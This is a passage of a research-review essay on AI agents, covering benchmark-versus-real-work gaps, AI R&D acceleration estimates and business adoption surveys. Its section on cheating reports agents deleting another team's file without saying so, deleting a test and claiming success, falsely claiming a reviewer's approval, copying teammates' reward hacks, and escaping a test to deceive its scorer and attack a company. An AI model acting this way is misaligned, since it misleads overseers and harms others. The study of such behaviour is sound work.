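Naam takes the long horizons in this comparison from estimates, not from METR's measurements. The estimates start with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and convert that score into a METR-style horizon. Naam also answers the objection that this index may not be the ideal measure. The objection is fair, but an error in the conversion would have to be very large to account for a factor of 33.

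A bigger difficulty is that the hours may refer to different people's time. METR times skilled people who are new to the project. In its first paper on time horizons, METR reported that such contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix the same problems in METR's own code. OpenAI's classifier estimates how long a person would take. If its estimates are for a researcher who knows the project, an hour at OpenAI corresponds to many hours on METR's scale. A factor of five would reduce Naam's gap of 33 to almost seven, and a factor of 18 would reduce it to less than two.

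Using the 80% horizon also makes the gap look larger. OpenAI's agents had a 50% horizon of a little over two hours in October, by the table's estimate, and the best models had one of about 40 hours on METR's tasks. The ratio is about 17, half of Naam's.

Naam's addendum discusses a related objection, that some real requests are impossible to fulfill, for instance because the data does not exist or the agent cannot access it. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent must succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent can reach 80% at any task length. METR's tasks have known solutions, so its benchmark mostly avoids this problem.

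Very short horizons are also hard to measure precisely. Nguyen and Fithian found that a 25-minute task in METR's collection is barely harder for an AI than a three-minute one. If the same is true of work inside Google, a slightly better agent could have a horizon of 25 minutes instead of nine, and the ratio of 41 would fall to about 15.

These points make 33 and 41 poor estimates of how much the benchmarks exaggerate, but a gap remains. Agents that complete week-long benchmark tasks half the time fail most half-day office tasks when nobody helps them, and METR expects worse results on messy work. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict. This is harder to explain by a difference in units, because both measures would grow at the same rate even if an hour on METR's scale equaled a fifth or a tenth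 of an hour on OpenAI's.

### Paid work outside the AI companies

AI researchers are unusual users because they know how agents work and write their instructions accordingly. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in October 2025, tests agents on 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including 3D product models, architectural plans and video animation. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than about 11 hours. Human judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version.

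In the first results, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. GPT-5 managed 1.7%, although on METR's curve it would complete an 11-hour software task about a fifth of the time. This large gap can't come from researchers choosing what to delegate, because every agent got the same projects. Much of it probably reflects the kind of work, since many projects require an agent to see and judge images, video or 3D shapes. But these results are more than a year old, and they don't show how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would do.

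Companies' own accounts are more recent but much less exact. *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026) describes how the mining company Freeport-McMoRan used agents for six months to process about $500 million of sales invoices for one product line. The invoices are complicated because the price depends on the by-products in each load. The company reports significant savings and plans to extend the system to other products. It had looked for high-volume, laborious, data-heavy work, so its success is weak evidence of how well agents would do in the rest of the business.

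Kyndryl, a technology services company, stopped counting its agents because the count "wasn't telling me the true story", said its chief information officer, Kim Basile. Salesforce, which sells agents, cut its own from hundreds to a few. Neither company's executive could say how many of its workflows now involve agents, so the share of work that agents do can be unknown even inside a single firm.

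### Cheating and unchecked work

Delegation costs a firm least when nobody has to check the result, so how an agent fails matters as much as how often. Dealing with an agent's report that it could not finish takes a few minutes of a person's time, but if an agent makes unfinished work look finished, people have to check everything it does.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's figure is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one example from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

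| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom models is clear, but the differences among the top few are uncertain, since the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. A newer model from the same company usually did better, as with the two versions of Claude Opus, so companies may be able to train models not to cheat. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

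If a firm gives an agent a thousand jobs a month and the agent cheats on 0.8% of them, it cheats on eight, and the firm doesn't know which. That may be acceptable for invoices of a few hundred dollars, since human clerks make mistakes too. If the jobs are changes to a bank's payment software, it isn't acceptable, and the firm will have to pay people to check all thousand.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions, rather than test scenarios like Gray Swan's. In about 2% of them, the agent seriously misrepresented its success. One agent deleted a test it could not convert, then reported that it had converted the set. In a similar share of sessions, agents evaded monitoring, for example by falsely claiming that a review agent had approved their work.

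These rates mostly describe agents working alone, while firms increasingly run several together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% did when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's attempt, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

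Something similar happened outside an experiment in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. A low rate for a single agent therefore does not reliably predict how a team of agents will behave.

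### What dated results can say about 2036

Every study here tested models that newer ones have replaced or soon will. METR's developers went from a measured slowdown to a probable speed-up within about a year, and the rate of unaided success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. Because results can change this quickly, a level such as 2.5% or 46% is not a forecast.

The gap between benchmarks and real work could be more useful if it is stable. If the ratio stayed at 33, performance in real work would lag behind benchmarks by about a year and a half at METR's faster growth rate and about three years at the slower one. But Naam finds that the gap grew from June to October. If it keeps growing, the lag will grow too and could last well beyond 2036.

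The records are too short and too rough to show which of these will happen. In the table of OpenAI's results, the 80% horizon rose from 13 minutes in March to 17 in October. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 36% instead of 35%, the horizon would have been about 14 minutes, and ten more years of growth at that pace would leave it under 20. At 34%, it would have been about 21 minutes, and the same extrapolation would give about 1,000 hours, or half a working year.

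## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

The extrapolations so far assume that agents improve at a fixed pace, but that pace could change because agents now do some of the research that produces better agents. The AI research speed-up is the factor by which using AI accelerates the development of better AI.

The amount by which AI speeds up AI research matters more to a ten-year forecast than any other quantity, because errors in the others mostly move a date by a few years. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it doubles 17 times in a decade. If AI doubled the pace once, at the start, the horizon would double 34 times and end up about 130,000 times longer than it would have otherwise. If faster progress then led to still faster progress, no fixed rate could describe the decade. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which progress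 that would take many years at the current rate takes only months.

This feedback is often called "recursive self-improvement". In a July note, two researchers at METR (2026) point out that some writers apply the term to any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback that makes growth faster than exponential, or that needs no people. People who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

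### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time researchers at Anthropic, who interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

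METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main published evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the confidence interval understates the uncertainty.

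Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, without a lasting change of pace. Unreleased internal models make that argument much harder, so an outsider with only public benchmark scores could have missed the acceleration.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but says this judgment is substantially uncertain. Its reasons are not public. The terms of the assessment allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information, and allowed METR to say whether its findings depended on the redacted information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

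The claim that Anthropic's scores are rising faster is much easier for outsiders to check than the claim that AI is the cause. METR's staff saw the evidence and had no obvious reason to exaggerate, so their judgment deserves weight, but it is the judgment of a small team about one company.

Anthropic's estimates had been moving in the same direction. In April, its report on Mythos Preview put the speed-up from AI "well short of" a doubling. In August, it publicly described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the August report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version.

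A twofold speedup matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. That gives the company reasons to look fast to investors and cautious to regulators, which makes the outside estimate more valuable.

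### Another explanation for the faster progress

When METR included models from all developers, it found that progress had sped up by a factor of only 1.4. METR's possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of comments by a pseudonymous writer, suggests a third. Progress at the frontier roughly doubled in pace in mid-to-late 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. That doubling came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025. After each change, growth looked roughly steady at the new pace. Perhaps Anthropic simply benefited from reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did.

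This would also help explain the 1.4 figure. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so for the industry as a whole it already includes many months of OpenAI's faster progress.

METR partly agrees. It thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but claims that AI is the main reason progress is *still* fast a year later. The two explanations lead to very different forecasts, because a new training method could raise the pace once and leave it there, while help from AI should grow as the AI improves. The published scores are not yet enough to distinguish the two explanations, but another year of scores might be. If Anthropic's pace rises well above twice the old one without a comparable new method, nostalgebraist's explanation will look much weaker.

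### Google DeepMind's two statements

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, by contrast, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its own AI research in its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict this in a *Financial Times* interview on 29 November. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the interview and reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. AI systems now help Google's researchers design models, generate training data and find errors.

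The statements are compatible if "end-to-end" means the whole project, including time spent waiting. Suppose a project takes ten weeks of programming and ten weeks of waiting for training runs. An agent that halves the programming time shortens the project from 20 weeks to 15, a speed-up of only 1.33, even though the programming itself goes twice as fast. The release schedule is also a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November, but the versions differed in how they balanced speed and depth, so they were not four successive improvements.

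Google's position may also have changed in those six weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have been promoting the product. The safety report is better evidence than an interview because it was written to assess the speed-up. If the report is right, the doubling at Anthropic was not industry-wide in October 2026.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much more in three steps. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.

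Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the software that uses that power. AI researchers improve the software. If training compute has kept growing at the same rate, software must account for the whole acceleration, so its rate of progress must have more than doubled. Cotra estimates that it rose to 2.5 to 3 times its earlier rate, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.

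The estimate depends on how much of the earlier progress came from software. If software supplied half, its progress must triple for total progress to double, because the other half stays the same. If it supplied two thirds, its progress must reach 2.5 times its earlier level. This step also assumes that a point on the capability index always represents the same proportional gain in computing power and efficiency combined.

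Next, Cotra considers how researchers improve software. They need ideas and programming, which is labour, but they also need computing power to run experiments. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics, and gives the two inputs equal weight:

software progress = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If AI speeds up only the labour, labour must increase by the square of the desired speed-up, so making software progress 2 to 3 times faster needs 4 to 9 times the labour. This assumes equal weights. If labour had a weight of one third, the same speed-up would need 8 to 27 times the labour.

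The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Anthropic used to compensate by hiring people and buying chips fast enough to sustain the old pace. To sustain the new pace without more chips than planned, AI has to contribute more and more. Cotra thinks the necessary speed-up of labour may have reached a factor of about 10 after several months. This assumes that improvements get harder in proportion to the progress already made, and that hiring has not accelerated.

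Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up of labour to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. Having ten times as many researchers would be different, because they would get in one another's way.

Small changes in the starting value greatly change the result. The table applies the first two steps to METR's range, assuming that software previously accounted for half of all progress.

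| Overall speed-up | Software progress | Research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 times faster | 2.6 times |
| 2 | 3 times faster | 9 times |
| 3 | 5 times faster | 25 times |

Cotra notes that a figure of 10 fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who estimate their own speed-up at about 12. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because the developers in METR's 2025 trial could not tell whether AI had made them faster or slower. In May, METR (2026) also criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions.

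Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, instead estimated the speed-up of labour from how much code people produced. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helped only with that, the same kind of formula implies that each researcher became √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

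Surprisingly, this figure is between 2.75 and 3.1 whether or not code can substitute for other research work. If it can't, agents must have sped up coding enormously to produce eight times the code, which gave researchers a lot more time for other work. If it can, a smaller speed-up was enough, because researchers moved most of their time into coding.

Kwa's estimate depends more on whether the new code is as good as the old. In METR's first trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for this wordiness lowers the estimate to about 2. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5 and says others at METR disagree.

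Coding alone can hardly explain the difference between Kwa's estimate for the spring and Cotra's for the autumn. Anthropic's output of code had risen from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026, but by Kwa's formula, a tenfold speed-up from coding alone would require a hundredfold increase. If Cotra is right, AI must now be helping a great deal with other parts of research, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. In April, Anthropic still said that the acceleration was mostly in engineering, not in research judgment.

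### A simple model of the feedback

A doubling in one year does not show whether progress will keep accelerating. That depends mainly on how much improvement researchers get for their effort. Let A stand for the quality of AI software, and let r be the number of doublings of quality that one doubling of research effort buys. In the simplest model, AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, so software that is twice as good does twice as much research. The growth rate of A is then proportional to

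A^(1 − 1/r)

Each doubling of software quality doubles the research effort. But ideas get harder to find, so keeping the same pace requires 1/r doublings of effort for each doubling of quality. If r is 1.2, that is 0.83 doublings, which is less than the software provides, so growth speeds up by about 12% with each doubling of quality. If r is 0.8, it is 1.25 doublings, which is more than the software provides, so growth slows by about 16% each time.

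The numbers in the next table are illustrative. They assume that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14 months | 4.8 years | about 25 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 11 months | 4 months | about 6 years |

After ten years, software would be about 70 times as good as at the start if r = 0.8, and about a thousand times as good if r = 1. At r = 1.2, the formula reaches infinity after about nine years, so something it leaves out would have to limit growth before then. Yet the r = 0.8 and r = 1.2 cases reach their second doubling less than four months apart. Measuring r from the first two years of data would therefore require very precise data, and a capability index whose speed-up could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 is not precise enough.

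Researchers can also estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) collects the available figures. Estimates of the annual gain in efficiency range from about threefold for the main stage of training to tenfold for the whole process. The number of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and the number of staff grows two- to threefold. If total research effort also grew 3.3-fold a year, r would be 0.92 with the lowest efficiency gain and 1.9 with the highest, so the existing evidence does not show whether r is above or below 1.

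An r above 1 is also not enough to guarantee that progress accelerates. The simple model assumes that software twice as good does twice as much research, but people still do part of the work, and AI helps with some tasks more than others. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply r by how strongly research effort responds to better AI and by how strongly AI's capability responds to better software. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even without more people or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

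In a rough calculation from September, they found that this would happen if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents arrived, the actual increase has been around 9% per point. By this estimate, the feedback is about three fifths as strong as it needs to be, though it has recently been getting stronger. The calculation relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity, which is a serious weakness. It also came before METR's assessment, and if Cotra's tenfold figure is anywhere near right, 9% is probably too low.

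The simple model also has no delays. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds the time between an improvement in AI and the resulting gain in research productivity. A company has to train the better AI, test it and get its researchers to use it. In the table, the tenth doubling at r = 1.2 takes four months. If these steps take six months, that pace is impossible, whatever the value of r.

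### Computing power and harder ideas

According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) examines what the findings imply for each of three stages in the feedback loop: better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI.

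Davidson's view changed most on how strongly better AI increases labour. A moderate rise in the capability index brought a large rise in labour, a much stronger effect than Davidson had expected.

A shortage of computing power for experiments would limit how much extra labour adds to total effort. Some economists think that more labour is useless without more experiments, and vice versa. Davidson argues that METR's result rules out the strictest form of this view, because labour sped up, the growth of computing power did not, and progress still doubled. A shortage could still appear later. In Cotra's formula, a hundredfold increase in labour makes software progress ten times faster, but the formula may stop applying long before that, when researchers have more good ideas than they can test. Cunningham and colleagues report that the one attempt to measure how far labour can replace experiments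 was inconclusive.

Some improvements also work only in very large models. Researchers can't discover or use them without larger training runs, however fast they think.

A slower feedback loop runs through the economy, as better models bring in revenue that companies spend on more computing power. Todd (2026) reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Much of this acceleration comes from Anthropic becoming a larger part of the total, since its revenue has been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues warn that shortages of electricity or capital could slow the growth of computing power.

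Davidson became only slightly more optimistic about how much research effort improves AI, which depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Some recent progress came from reasoning training, which gave more improvement for the effort than expected. Davidson points out that anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should instead raise their estimate of how much research effort improves AI, since something made progress faster. That holds for the past year, but if the cause was one unusually good method, as nostalgebraist suspects, it is weak evidence of how much the next doubling of effort will improve AI.

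The history of other technologies is discouraging, because steady progress in industries from farming to semiconductors has required ever more research. Cunningham and colleagues also describe how AI research could go through a "growth spurt" that ends. For example, if a piece of software already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, no agent can make it more than twice as efficient. Similarly, if training a model involves two equally expensive steps and agents can improve only one, they can cut the total cost by at most half.

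Davidson updates strongly towards full automation of AI research being closer than it seemed, but only moderately towards progress continuing to accelerate afterwards, which Davidson thinks "could go either way". Even without that continued acceleration, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster.

Faster AI research might also speed up progress in only some capabilities. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, but not at most paid work. Progress inside the AI companies could then accelerate for years while the agents available to a hospital or an insurer improved at the old pace, even without counting any delay in adopting them.

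## Surveys of how many firms and people use agents

In the two weeks to 4 October 2026, 24.6% of American firms with employees used AI in some part of their business, according to US Census Bureau data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey a few months earlier, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations used AI regularly. The two surveys cover different organisations and define use differently. Neither figure separates agents from chatbots, and figures for agents alone are scarcer and less reliable.

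### The Census Bureau's count

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, calls the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey the best source for the share of American firms that use AI. The Bureau divides a sample of 1.2 million firms into six groups and surveys one every two weeks, so each firm gets the questions every 12 weeks. About 20,000 firms answer each time.

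The share of firms using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 19.8% in early April 2026, then somewhat faster to 24.6% in early October. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) covers December to early May, when the share was between 17% and 20%. It reports that about 40% of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with 34% in finance and insurance and 14% in retail.

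Use is much more common among large firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six survey rounds up to early October and found a rate of 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees. The rate was lowest for firms with five to nine employees, at 21.1%, and slightly higher for those with fewer than five, at 23.3%.

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Bureau added a supplement with more detailed questions. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed about 117,000 responses, from roughly 10% of the firms contacted. They reported that 18% of firms used AI and that 32% of employees worked at these firms, whether or not they used AI themselves.

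The share of jobs is much higher than the share of firms because firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but provide 56% of the jobs. Weighting Willison's October rates by such shares gives about 23% of firms and 34% of jobs. The true share of jobs is probably higher, because this calculation treats a firm with 300 employees like one with 300,000.

### How a change of wording moved the result

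Until autumn 2025, the Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services", wording meant to leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails. In November it began asking instead about use "in any of its business functions".

Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, an American research organisation, points out that the share of firms answering yes rose from 10% in September to 17.3% in November. The share had grown by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September. At that pace, it would have grown by less than one point in the next two months, so the new wording probably accounts for more than six points of the 7.3-point rise.

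A furniture maker whose only use of AI was a chatbot that wrote its advertisements should have answered no in September and yes in November. The results by sector fit this explanation. According to Allen, the rate in manufacturing rose by 159% between the two versions, compared with 47% in professional services, where writing and analysis are often what the firm sells.

The wording of the survey question could also determine whether a forecast comes true. A prediction in early 2025 that a fifth of American firms would use AI by late 2026 would have come true in May under the new question. The share measured by the old question would have reached only about 14% by late 2026 if it had kept growing at its earlier pace.

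The Bureau changed the question again on 19 October 2026 because of an executive order. It now asks firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", and explains that this was formerly called AI. The examples are also new and include virtual agents for customer service. In the first two rounds with this wording, 24.2% and 25.0% of firms said yes, compared with 24.6% before. The new name seems to have made little difference, though a small effect would be hard to see because the share also moves when the wording stays the same. It fell by 1.4 points between two rounds in early 2026.

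People have misread such dips before. Willison recalls a September 2025 chart by the investment company Apollo in which AI use among large firms appeared to fall from about 14% to 12% over the summer. A year later the rate for these firms was about 40%. Much of that increase came from the broader survey question, but the rate also rose by about ten points after February 2026, when the wording did not change.

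### Why other surveys report more

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few surveys with separate questions about agents. The survey covered 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June, and defined agents as AI systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their organisation had moved beyond experiments and pilots and was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among respondents from smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

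With 595 respondents from large organisations, a 13-point increase is probably too big to be chance. But an organisation needs only one function to count. When Tinkoff and colleagues asked about each function separately, the highest figure was 12% of all respondents, for agents in IT, and the figure for manufacturing was 3%.

Payment records show that more than half of the businesses using Ramp, a company that handles business spending, paid for AI in September 2026. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports this result but labels Ramp's customers "all businesses". Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, gives the exact figure as 55.9% and notes that it excludes free tools but includes subscriptions that staff may rarely use.

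The table combines these figures with the three surveys that Allen compares.

| Survey | Date | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | December 2025 | Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | November 2025 | Workers who use generative AI in their jobs | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | November 2025 | Workers whose firm uses AI | 78% |
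| Survey of Business Uncertainty | November 2025 | Workers whose firm uses language models | 54% |
| Ramp | September 2026 | Ramp customers that paid for AI | 55.9% |
| McKinsey | May–June 2026 | Respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI | Nearly 90% |
| McKinsey | May–June 2026 | Respondents from large organisations that are scaling agents | 40% |

Allen thinks the biggest reason for the gap between the Census figure and the other two surveys is whether they represent firms or workers. The Census supplement, published after Allen's note, provides data to test this explanation against the Survey of Business Uncertainty, in which the Atlanta Fed asks executives about their firms. Weighting the Census results by employment raises them from 18% to 32%, which closes only 14 of the 60 points between 18% and the other survey's 78%, so the remaining 46 points must have other causes.

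Part of the rest probably comes from what people think counts as use. Allen suggests that firms may still take the Census question to mean substantial use, since the Bureau designed the original version to ask about that. The Bureau also asks only about the past two weeks, so it could miss a firm that uses AI once a quarter.

Survey respondents also differ in how much they know about AI use at their firms. In late 2025, 10% to 11% of firms in the Census survey said they did not know whether they used AI. If all of them did, the share of firms using AI would still have been no higher than about 29%. Workers may also use AI without their employer's formal approval. In the supplement, employees used AI for their work at 23% of firms, while 18% of firms reported using it as a business.

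Executives may feel pressure to say that their firm uses AI. This could bias the Survey of Business Uncertainty and McKinsey's survey, where senior managers and executives made up more than 70% of the respondents who use AI in their own jobs. About 36% of all McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion, though very few firms are that large.

McKinsey also advises companies on using AI, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. A sponsor's choice of sample and wording can affect a survey's results, though a commercial interest doesn't make the figures wrong. In *2025 Survey of Product Impact in the Connected Economy*, written for CCIA, a technology trade association, Wagener (2025) reports that about two in five American adults use generative AI for work. This isn't comparable with the 41% in the table, which is a share of workers. Only about six in ten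 American adults are in the labour force, so the association's figure implies that nearly two thirds of workers use generative AI.

For forecasting, a series with the same sample and question each year is more useful than choosing between the 18% and 78% figures. The Census series has kept both the same for breadth since November 2025, apart from the new name. McKinsey has two years of data on agents, which is a start, but its respondents are not a representative sample of firms.

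### How much work firms and workers hand over

The Census supplement also covers how extensively firms use AI, with questions about 15 business functions. Among firms that used AI, 57% used it in three functions or fewer. The most common function was sales and marketing, where 52% of these firms used it. Since only 18% of all American firms used AI, about 9% used it in sales and marketing.

Workers mostly used generative AI for tasks that a chatbot can do. Bonney and colleagues report that among firms whose workers used it, 85% named writing or editing, 50% searching for information and 47% analysing documents. Two thirds of firms used AI only to help people with tasks. Of the firms that had replaced some tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number.

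Many people also use AI only a little. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. 69% of firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, about 4% of a 40-hour week. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week.

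These surveys cover AI in general. AI companies' records give more detail about agents, but cover only each company's own customers. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other office work, with that of ChatGPT over the four weeks to 11 June 2026. It counts both users and tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces. The researchers all either work for OpenAI or did the study as its paid contractors.

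| | Share of active users who used Codex | Share of tokens from Codex |
|---|---|---|
| People with personal accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| People with business accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

The second row implies that the average business user of Codex got about ten times as many tokens from it as the average business user of ChatGPT got from ChatGPT. Agents look like a minority tool when counted by users, although the token count suggests that they already dominate business use. Neither count measures how much work people delegate to agents. An agent that reads files, runs tests and rewrites code produces far more text than a chatbot that answers a question, so a 63% share of tokens does not mean a 63% share of the work.

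Heavy users also account for much of the total. Codex produced 88.3% of all tokens generated by engineers with business accounts, but only 26.8% of the average engineer's tokens. In legal jobs, the figures were 17.6% and 1.9%, so a few lawyers used agents heavily while most did not use them at all.

The tasks people give Codex have become longer. The share of personal users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. Part of the rise could come from people using Codex more, since someone who makes 50 requests a month is more likely to include a long one than someone who makes five. The figure also includes requests whether or not Codex completed them, and OpenAI's own researchers found in October that agents finished only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help.

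OpenAI's staff are the clearest example of how quickly depth of use can grow. In January 2026, the company's legal and recruiting teams hardly used Codex. By early April it produced about 20% of their tokens, and within another month about 75%. But OpenAI had run training sessions, and its staff can use as much AI as they like. A hospital has to pay for every token and protect patients' records, so it will probably take longer.

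### Revenue and call-centre jobs

AI companies are earning more and some jobs are starting to disappear. Both would be expected if firms were giving agents more work, though neither measures adoption directly.

Anthropic's revenue grew fivefold between January and August 2025, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey*. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), based on a securities filing, reports revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier.

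Customers would hardly pay so much just to experiment, so this revenue is good evidence that some of them now use AI more heavily. But revenue does not show how many firms are paying or whether they are using agents. A few software companies with very large bills could produce the same total as thousands of firms with small ones. Some of the growth may also have come from customers who switched from other AI companies. And when prices fall, revenue understates the growth in use.

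This growth also cannot continue for long. Anthropic's revenue was 47% higher in the third quarter than in the second. At that rate, it would grow 4.7-fold each year and reach about $7 trillion a year after three more years.

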